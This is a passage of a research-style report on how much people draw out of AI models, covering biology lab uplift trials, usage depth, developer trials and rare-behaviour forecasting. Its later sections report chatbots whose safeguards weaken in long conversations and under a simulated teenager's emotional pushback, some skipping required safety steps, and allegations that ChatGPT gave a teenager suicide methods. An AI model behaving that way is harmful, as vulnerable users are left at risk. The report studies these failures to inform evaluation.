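Hong and colleagues report that participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the assembly task. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but requested the right materials at about the same rate.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later read the AI group's conversations and reconstructed what each participant had done (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They focused on a step that needs no laboratory skill. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. They had the full sequences, so a model given enough information should have been able to work out the answer.

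In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so it looked as if the other 44 had failed because of their laboratory technique. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked participants' notebooks to see what they had used in their last attempt.

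| Stage of the DNA assembly task | People with AI who reached it |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 used the wrong fragments or the wrong method in their last attempt, so they could not have succeeded however carefully they worked. At most 17 failed only because of what they did in the laboratory, far fewer than the original 44. Much of the blame therefore belongs to the advice people followed rather than to their laboratory work.

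The model was not necessarily at fault in all 31 cases, since a participant could have left the sequences out of a prompt or ignored a correct recommendation. But a language model should have been especially useful at this step, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. People without AI also did slightly better overall, with 14 of 76 completing the task compared with 12 of 77 people with AI.

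Twelve of the 29 people who got the fragments and method right succeeded, a rate of 41% for the practical part of the task and about twice the 21% implied by the original count. This is best read as an upper estimate, because those 29 were probably more careful or more able than the others, and so more likely to do well in the laboratory too. If none of the other 31 could have done the practical work, the rate for all 60 would be 20%. Counting only the last attempt may also make technique look less important than it was. Someone who chose correctly at first, made a mistake in the laboratory and then switched to the wrong fragments would count as having chosen badly.

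### Newer models and poorly written prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the models from the trial with models from 2026. The newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most, such as choosing the wrong fragments or assembly method. They also handle low-quality prompts much better. The researchers therefore think a trial with current models could find more uplift.

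The finding about prompts matters because novices often do not know which details to include. They need less skill to draw out a model's ability if it can answer vague or badly worded questions correctly. The finding also makes two of the explanations for the trial's result hard to separate. When a 2025 model gave a wrong answer to a poor prompt, one could attribute the error to the user's wording or to the model's inability to handle it. If a 2026 model answers the same prompt correctly, users get more from AI without having learned anything.

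By a rough calculation, better advice might have raised the number of people in the AI group who finished the DNA task from 12 to about 25, or 32% of the group. This assumes that all 60 people who requested materials would have used the right fragments and method, and that 41% of them would have succeeded. If the people who chose wrongly would also have failed in the laboratory, the number would have stayed at 12. Only 18% of the AI group produced enough virus, so better advice on DNA assembly alone could not have raised the success rate for all three core tasks above 18%.

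Further tests of models alone cannot show how much of this improvement would reach users. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) uses a simulator to check models' plans for DNA assembly. The test uses a single request from a scientist, whereas a novice might ask many confused questions over several weeks. It does not measure whether the plans improve laboratory results, and the simulator cannot reproduce all the variation in materials and handling that can ruin an experiment.

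After learning the trial's results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only slow progress. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. The 2026 forecast may be too low if current models have stopped making the mistakes that held back many participants.

### Smaller laboratory tests

An earlier, very small pilot gave a more encouraging result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. The work took three days. Five people had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

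Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. If AI made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. Specialists helped people who were stuck, sometimes with writing a better prompt, so the scores do not measure what either group could have done alone. The researchers say the pilot was too small to give statistically significant results and the task was too easy to separate the groups well, since most people without AI eventually completed it.

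The researchers' observations of how people used AI are more informative than the scores. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, because they thought beginners might prefer it to text. Most people found it distracting and went back to written instructions. It also kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but users then complained that reading its long, detailed answers slowed them down.

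A written test could easily miss an error like the red button. An expert would ignore the instruction at once, but a beginner may spend a long time looking for the button. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, argues that a plausible account of a procedure tends to score well on text-only tests, even though a slight error in it can make the work fail in a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, as a safeguard against misuse. That would also make the models less useful to students and other legitimate beginners.

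The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more worrying results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

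These findings do not contradict those of Hong and colleagues. Writing a feasible protocol is more like the tasks in the planning trials than like eight weeks of practical work, and a fivefold increase may be only a few percentage points if hardly anyone succeeds without AI. Novices' success with AI also doesn't show by itself that AI helped them, since 55% of Active Site's internet group learned to grow human cells without it. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies, including the institute's, as either pilots with at most ten people or short tests.

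Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models and users improve, and METR has called for laboratory trials about every six months. Most of the cost is fixed, so once researchers have recruited participants, they can add another model fairly cheaply. A repeat could also give some participants the 2025 models. If people with newer models did better on the same tasks, the improvement would be due to the models and not to people being more used to AI.

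## How deeply people use AI in everyday work

People at work decide for themselves what to ask a model and how much effort to put in, unlike participants in the medical and biology trials, who had a set task and a reason to finish it. Many never find out what else the model could have done. AI companies can see much of this behavior in their usage records, which cover far more people than any trial but rarely show whether the resulting work was good.

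### Seven times as much reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI counts the tokens in this reasoning and treats the total as a sign of how deeply someone uses ChatGPT. In its January 2026 report on the capability overhang, OpenAI found that a subscriber at the 95th percentile on ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month plan, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber.

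OpenAI also found that heavy users draw almost three times as much reasoning per message as typical users. If this figure and the previous one describe roughly the same people, heavy users also send a little over twice as many messages. They must be asking harder questions or choosing longer thinking times, as well as using ChatGPT more often.

OpenAI looked only at Plus subscribers so that everyone in the comparison had the same models and tools. This leaves out the heaviest users, who tend to be on more expensive plans, so OpenAI thinks the figure understates the gap. Including only subscribers also makes countries hard to compare. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use of reasoning, but the $20 subscription is a larger share of income there, so the people who pay for it are probably unusually keen.

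The sevenfold figure is a poor measure of unused ability. Even if every subscriber got exactly what they needed, a programmer would use far more reasoning tokens than someone who mostly asks for recipes, because easy questions need few of them. Token counts also don't measure the quality of an answer. A badly worded question might need more tokens than a clear one, because the model has to infer what the user meant.

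OpenAI's figures on tools that people have never tried are better evidence. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, its plan for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Some of them may not need these tools, but that is hard to judge without trying them. But 86% had used reasoning at least once, so most of the gap at such companies must come from how often and how well people use it.

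OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The workers estimated the savings themselves, and people can be badly wrong about this, as METR found when it timed software developers.

### Leading and typical companies

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* makes a similar comparison between companies. Each month, OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user, the amount of text the models produce for each person. It calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". In June 2026, frontier firms had 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

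Some of this gap is inevitable because OpenAI ranks companies by the same token use it then compares. It also redoes the ranking every month, so the frontier firms in June may not be the same ones as in January. The gap's growth is more informative than its size, and agents probably explain much of that growth, since an agent can work for a long time on one request and produce a lot of text. By June, OpenAI's agent Codex accounted for 64% of the output tokens that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined.

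Plugins connect a model to a company's data and software, and skills are reusable instructions for a particular kind of work. Of the people who used OpenAI's products in a given week, 21% at frontier firms used plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms. For skills, the figures were 19% and 3%. Even at frontier firms, then, about four in five weekly users didn't use plugins, and about the same share didn't use skills.

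These percentages are easier to interpret than token counts, but the two are related. A plugin lets an agent do longer tasks, which produce more tokens and so move the company up the ranking. OpenAI has not shown that companies with more plugin users do better work or earn more. It accepts that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one.

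OpenAI also sells the products whose use it is measuring. It advises companies to close the gap by connecting agents to more of their data and tools, which would increase their use of its products. It cites its own staff, 95% of whom use plugins every week, as an example. The Next Web pointed out that an earlier OpenAI paper on its employees' use of Codex did not discuss whether the company encourages them to use it, and that no independent party had verified the figures. These concerns don't show that the numbers are false, but a company with a different product might have chosen a different measure of depth.

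OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives six months after their companies adopted ChatGPT. This makes it harder to treat heavy use as a sign of skill or seniority. Junior staff may be better at using AI, or they may do more of the writing and analysis it can help with.

### What people get by default

Most people use AI products with the default settings. These settings determine which model answers, how long it thinks and which tools it can use, so a company can change how much of a model's ability people get by changing the defaults, without users having to learn anything new.

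A change to ChatGPT in August 2025 allows a rough before-and-after comparison of how many people use reasoning models. Until then, users had to pick a reasoning model from a menu. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router that switches to deeper reasoning when needed (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that within days the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24% (quoted in Willison, 2025).

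The router must explain most of the increase, because it is unlikely that seven times as many free users suddenly became interested in reasoning models. There was no control group, though, and the much-publicised launch probably led some people to experiment. The figures show that hardly any free users chose the stronger models when the choice was left to them, but they don't measure whether people got better answers after the change or how often the router chose correctly.

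OpenAI has changed the defaults several times since then, as its announcements and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record.

| Date | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ChatGPT starts choosing when to reason | Free and paid plans |
| December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends | Free and Go, a low-cost plan |
| January and February 2026 | Standard thinking time gets shorter, twice | People using GPT-5.2 Thinking |
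| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default, with a "Think" button for harder questions | Free and Go |
| August 2026 | A slider sets how long GPT-5.6 Sol thinks | Plus and Pro |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna replaces GPT-5.6 Luna | Free and Go |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol replaces GPT-5.6 Sol | Plus and most higher plans |

OpenAI said it made the December change "to maximize choice", since free users could still select reasoning from a menu. Gizmodo called it a way to cut costs. The earlier figures suggest that few free users would select reasoning, but OpenAI did not say how many kept using it after the change.

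The changes to thinking time also show a weakness in OpenAI's measure of depth. When the company shortened the standard setting, subscribers who asked the same questions as before would have used fewer reasoning tokens. OpenAI also lowered the longer "Extended" setting by mistake for more than three weeks, so people who had chosen it got less thinking time than they had asked for. A drop in reasoning per user during those weeks would have looked like shallower use.

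Better default models can help everyone at once. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) compares newer models with GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal questions. Answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the free default, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for subscribers. On this test, free users got most of the improvement without paying or changing their habits.

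Most people who open ChatGPT still do not get OpenAI's strongest model. After the October update, only the highest reasoning option in the chat tab used GPT-6 Astra, and it required a Pro plan. In late November, OpenAI began moving the tab to a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for chat (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*). Benchmark scores for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore don't measure the model that most ChatGPT users talk to.

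People change the default model when they have a reason to and know how. Sonnet is the default in Anthropic's Claude app, but Anthropic (2026) found that paying users chose the more capable Opus for 51% of their use in February 2026, including 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Developers who use Claude through their own software adjusted their choice of model to the task about twice as strongly. All of these users had already paid for a choice of models, so they are a poor guide to what free users would do.

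### Does experience help?

People might get more out of a model as they learn how to use it. Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, and found that the earlier group's conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, such as valuing a company, and was about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use.

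The drop from 5 to 3 points suggests that experienced users succeed more often partly because they choose tasks Claude is good at. Choosing those tasks may be a skill in itself, but it also means the 5-point figure overstates how much better these users are at any given task.

The remaining difference might not come from learning either. Skilled people often start early, and those who got poor results may have quit before Anthropic collected its data. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, but its controls cannot remove them, because two people in the same country who ask for the same financial analysis can still differ greatly in how well they understand finance. To isolate learning, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time and account for those who quit.

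Anthropic also had Claude judge whether each conversation succeeded. A person who writes clearly and says when a problem is solved may appear more successful than one who gets an equally good answer and closes the window. Clear writing may well improve the answers too. In an earlier report, Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's responses tended to match that of the user's input.

Knowing the subject seems to matter more than how long someone has had an account. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task from the transcript, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to check and who corrected whom. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that it had met the user's goal and there was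 firm evidence, such as software passing its tests.

Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. Much of the difference came from sessions where something went wrong. Novices abandoned 19% of those sessions without having written any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. An accountant who knows exactly what a script must check can be rated an expert without knowing the programming language.

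The link between expertise and success is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it because both ratings come from the same transcript. A session in which Claude keeps correcting the user is likely to be rated as both a novice's session and a failed one. Anthropic also found that each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. The gap shrank a lot when Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work and several other factors. Each step up the five-point expertise scale then went with 9% more actions and 13% more output, which comes to only about 40% more actions and 60% more words over the whole scale.

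### How much freedom people give an agent

Experienced users also let agents do more without asking for approval. By default, Claude Code waits for the user to approve each action, but people can turn this off. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often too, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

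Users who reached 750 sessions differed from ordinary users in more than practice. The data covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so reaching 750 sessions by the time of the study meant averaging about five a day. Someone who uses a programming agent that much was probably comfortable with it from the start, or soon had too many sessions to approve every step.

Anthropic concluded in a report republished by The Greek Courier (2026) that the latitude people give models "lags behind what they can handle". It cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, whereas a typical turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The two numbers are hard to compare because METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take humans, and an agent may do the same work much faster. The model also fails half the tasks of that length, so a developer who would have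 to repair the failures has good reason to hand over less.

### A better model or better prompts?

An experiment can separate learning from early adoption by assigning models at random. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others used its successor, DALL-E 3, without knowing which one they had. Software scored how closely each image resembled the target.

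People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, and their prompts were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, the researchers ran the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This let them split the improvement into two parts:

*total gain = (old prompts on the new model − old prompts on the old model) + (new prompts on the new model − old prompts on the new model)*

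The part in the first brackets is the gain from a better model alone, which was 0.0084 on the similarity score. The rest is the gain from writing different prompts, which was about the same at 0.0079. Running the newer prompts through DALL-E 2 brought no significant benefit, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

The split is imprecise. Going by the reported p-value, prompts could account for anywhere from less than a tenth to about nine-tenths of the gain. The total gain was also small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, people adapted in a session that typically lasted 22 minutes, and the benefit did not differ measurably between stronger and weaker performers.

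A third group used a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without telling them. The rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, although this kind of default is meant to spare people from having to learn. GPT-4 tended to add details, which may make a picture more attractive but don't help someone trying to copy a particular one. A rewriter that knew the user's goal might have helped.

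The half-and-half split is not a good estimate for office work today. The experiment took place in December 2023, and newer language models cope better with vague requests. It also involved images, and a person can see at once whether an image looks right. Someone who asks for legal advice or a spreadsheet gets much weaker feedback and may not learn as quickly. It is probably still true, though, that a company that reuses its old prompts with a new model can miss part of the improvement.

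### METR's trials with software developers

METR has measured whether AI saves time in real work. In its first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced programmers listed tasks they needed to do on open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Dubach (2026) notes that the programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

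METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. METR (2026) reports the results of both.

| Developers | Time needed with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

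Both of the newer estimates are compatible with no effect, even though the change among the returning developers looks large. METR also considers the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One wrote of avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline.

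The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks for which AI probably saves the most time. METR thinks the real speedup is likely larger than its estimates, but has only weak evidence of how much larger. Time had also become difficult to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once.

The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define in advance. The developer could believe that AI had slowed them down early on, but found that much harder to believe about later models, which needed far less guidance.

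Even with perfect data, the two trials could not show why developers had sped up, because the models improved, the developers gained experience and the mix of tasks changed between the first trial and the second. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Giving experienced and inexperienced users the same models on those fixed tasks would also help to separate the effect of better tools from the effect of users' skill with them.

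The programmers in the first trial were experts judging familiar work, yet they were wrong about whether AI helped them. Surveys in which office workers estimate their own time savings deserve at least as much doubt as those programmers' estimates.

### Agents that finish whole tasks

If someone can hand over a whole task in a sentence, skill at prompting may matter less. People are delegating more. According to Anthropic (2026), most use of Claude in mid-2025 was conversational, but by June 2026 sessions increasingly consisted of long-running tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a similar shift among the company's staff. Among individual Codex users, the share who had handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

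People who hand work to an AI agent still make some of the decisions. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only about 20% of those on how to do it. A user who doesn't know how to write a program can now leave most of that to the agent, but still has to know which program they need.

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, argues that this remaining part is very valuable. *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) describes how he gave GPT-6 Astra the text of a forthcoming book and asked for a trailer. In 45 minutes and without clear instructions, the model built an animated scene in 3D software, wrote a script and added voices and music. Mollick had not known that it could use the software. But Mollick chose the project, rejected a joke, noticed that the film was more ominous than the book and asked for another version.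 On this view, people who bring their own knowledge, taste and initiative get much more out of AI than those who don't.

The example can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone with no film-making experience could have made the same first request and received much the same trailer, which would have been far beyond what they could make alone. Mollick's corrections improved the result, but nobody compared it with what a less knowledgeable user would have got. A trial could make that comparison by giving novices and experts the same agent and having judges rate the finished work without knowing who had requested it.

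Some evidence suggests that better models help weaker users more. In the image experiment, the upgrade to DALL-E 3 slightly narrowed the gap between low and high performers, and 2026 models handle novices' poor biology prompts better than 2025 models did. In Claude Code, however, the five-point gap between software workers and others stayed the same over seven months, while both groups became more successful. Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise in the task starts to matter less, which would be a sign that models were providing judgement that users now have to supply themselves.

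Most people do not yet use AI agents. The Next Web cites figures that put the use of one such agent, Codex, at roughly 17% of organisations and under 1% of individuals. An agent that takes little skill to direct can narrow the gap in how much its users get out of AI, but while only some people use one, it widens the gap between them and everyone else.

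## When users draw out more than testers did

In most trials so far, people drew out less than the model could do. The reverse also happens. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using several models outscored each model working alone, and the effect is not limited to small tests like this one. Users vastly outnumber testers, can keep a conversation going for weeks and try things no tester thought of. Some also know a subject better than the testers or care more about the result. They may draw out a useful ability, such as proving a theorem, or behavior that the developer trained the model to avoid.

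### Rare behavior and many attempts

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. If every conversation carries the same independent chance *p*, then over *n* conversations:

*chance of at least one dangerous answer = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

The part in brackets is the chance that one conversation goes well. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* conversations do.

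| Conversations | Chance of at least one dangerous answer | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 3 million | 95% | 3 |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 10 |

If a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every million conversations, a team that ran 10,000 tests would almost certainly see none, but users would get about ten in the first 10 million conversations. The team's clean result would not show that the behavior was this rare, because a behavior that occurs 3 times in 10,000 conversations still has a 5% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests. At that rate, it would occur about 3,000 times in 10 million conversations.

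In practice, some requests are much more likely than others to produce a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each request its own "elicitation probability", the share of the model's answers to that request that would show the behavior over many attempts. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once in n requests becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Much of the risk tends to come from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a small test probably contains none of them.

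Their method uses the near misses in a small test to estimate how likely the worst requests in a large deployment are to elicit harmful output. They measure each test request's elicitation probability, usually by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence. They keep the ten highest probabilities and convert each to −log(−log *p*). On this scale, the highest probabilities tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line and extend it.

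Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 4.5 for 10,000 requests and about 3.4 for 100,000. The riskiest of the 100,000 requests would then produce the behavior about once in 2,400 tries, compared with once in a million for the riskiest of the 1,000.

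Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, some with only 100 requests, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by a lot. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low matter more than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

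That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but the conditions were favourable. The test requests and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. The researchers also never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, which they consider only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because in one of their experiments the forecasts became more biased the further they extended.

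A small test can also miss rare users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By the formula above, a trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 50% chance of including nobody in the first group, which would contain about 70,000 people among 100 million users. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to go wrong. This finds more failures, but the resulting error rates do not measure how often ordinary users encounter them.

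### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. For example, when a user first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

The company had planned to publish more on the subject later, but wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises made it important to do so now. On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and drew him away from people who could have helped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI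 rushed out GPT-4o, the model he used, without proper safety testing. A California court has since combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*.

A person in distress may defeat a safeguard, usually without trying to, by continuing to talk or by rejecting the model's first suggestion. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play teenagers in situations written by clinicians, and ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. When a chatbot refused a request or set a limit, they copied the conversation and continued it in different ways. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking. The copies were identical up to that point, so the difference in failures came from the teenager's reply and what followed.

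The researchers ran the conversations both with no added instructions and with a prompt explaining that the user was a teenager and how to keep them safe. Pushing back raised the failure rate in both cases.

| What the chatbot did wrong | Increase with no added prompt | Increase with teen-aware prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helped with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Gave a mental health diagnosis | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
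| Gave medication advice | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Gave a medical diagnosis | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |

The written reasoning of some chatbots suggests why. In about 6% of the cases that Mock and colleagues examined, the chatbot noticed a risk but decided to skip or postpone a step that the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Of the resulting replies, 68% failed. Respecting a user's wishes is usually right, so this behavior may be difficult to train away without making chatbots pushy in ordinary conversations.

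No real teenagers took part, and the conversations had at most 20 exchanges. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave newer models part of a conversation and scored only the next reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. With another 350 earlier messages included, they failed 41.1% of the time.

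The longer histories also contained more bad replies from the original chatbot, which the new model might have imitated. After trying to separate this from the effect of length, the researchers estimated that 100 extra messages still made a model about 4 percentage points more likely to encourage delusions and about 4 points less likely to discourage harm. But they had deliberately chosen harmful conversations, so the failure rates are much higher than a typical user would encounter.

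Other experiments found the same trend with simulated users. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three fairly small downloadable models. Their first replies to harmful requests were safe 85% to 100% of the time, but after about 50 replies to a persistent user, only 15% to 44% were safe. Most of the decline came within the first six replies, so even a fairly short conversation would have revealed a problem that single questions missed.

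The decline does not seem inevitable. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, simulated 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges with nine chatbots. Concerning behavior generally increased over a conversation, but newer models showed less of it than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concerning behavior. Its average worsened to 1.9 when an OpenAI model played the user and did the scoring, but this was still better than the other chatbots' scores in the main test.

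In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further updates had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. This second test used conversations in which the risk became clear only gradually. It must have been harder than the first, because a rate already above 95% could not rise by 50%. If the 50% is a relative increase, ChatGPT had responded safely in at most two-thirds of the second test's self-harm cases before the updates. OpenAI had apparently fixed much of the problem it first measured, then found another when it changed the test.

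### Techniques that users discovered

Users have also found better ways of working with a model than its developer had. The best-known example is step-by-step prompting. Matuschak describes the 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the paper on this technique, but leaves out that some users knew about it much earlier. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early GPT-3 users discovered it in July 2020, including people playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on the model. GPT-3 usually failed at simple multiplication when they asked for the answer directly, but it could often succeed if they wrote a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time.

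Gwern explains the improvement with arithmetic. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If breaking the problem into easier pieces raises the success rate per step to 99%, the overall rate rises to 95%. A model that answers at once cannot work through the steps separately.

Finding the technique took patience, so a few enthusiasts could draw out the ability while most people using the same model could not. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a LessWrong post from this period, a user describes guiding GPT-3 through a small programming problem in AI Dungeon. The user found the right prompts hard to write and nearly gave up several times. A reader who tried something similar got much worse results and asked whether there was a tutorial.

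*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) later showed that just adding the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer could make a model much more accurate. The accuracy of a newer OpenAI model rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set.

Companies now train models to reason this way by default, but outsiders still find large improvements by building better scaffolds. For example, Symbolica (2026), a company that makes software for AI agents, used a scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to score 36.08% on the public games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to work out. Without the scaffold, the same model scored about 0.25% and cost nearly nine times as much to run. A tester who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model could hardly play these games.

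ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model an official score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 without a scaffold, the highest of any model in July 2026. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had little time for testing and did not try the model's highest reasoning setting on these games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model completed every level with an openly available scaffold.

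The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* explains that ARC Prize excludes scaffolds from its official testing because it thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to solve new tasks without outside help. The rule is sensible for measuring how well a model reasons by itself, but it makes the official score a poor guide to what a user with good software can achieve.

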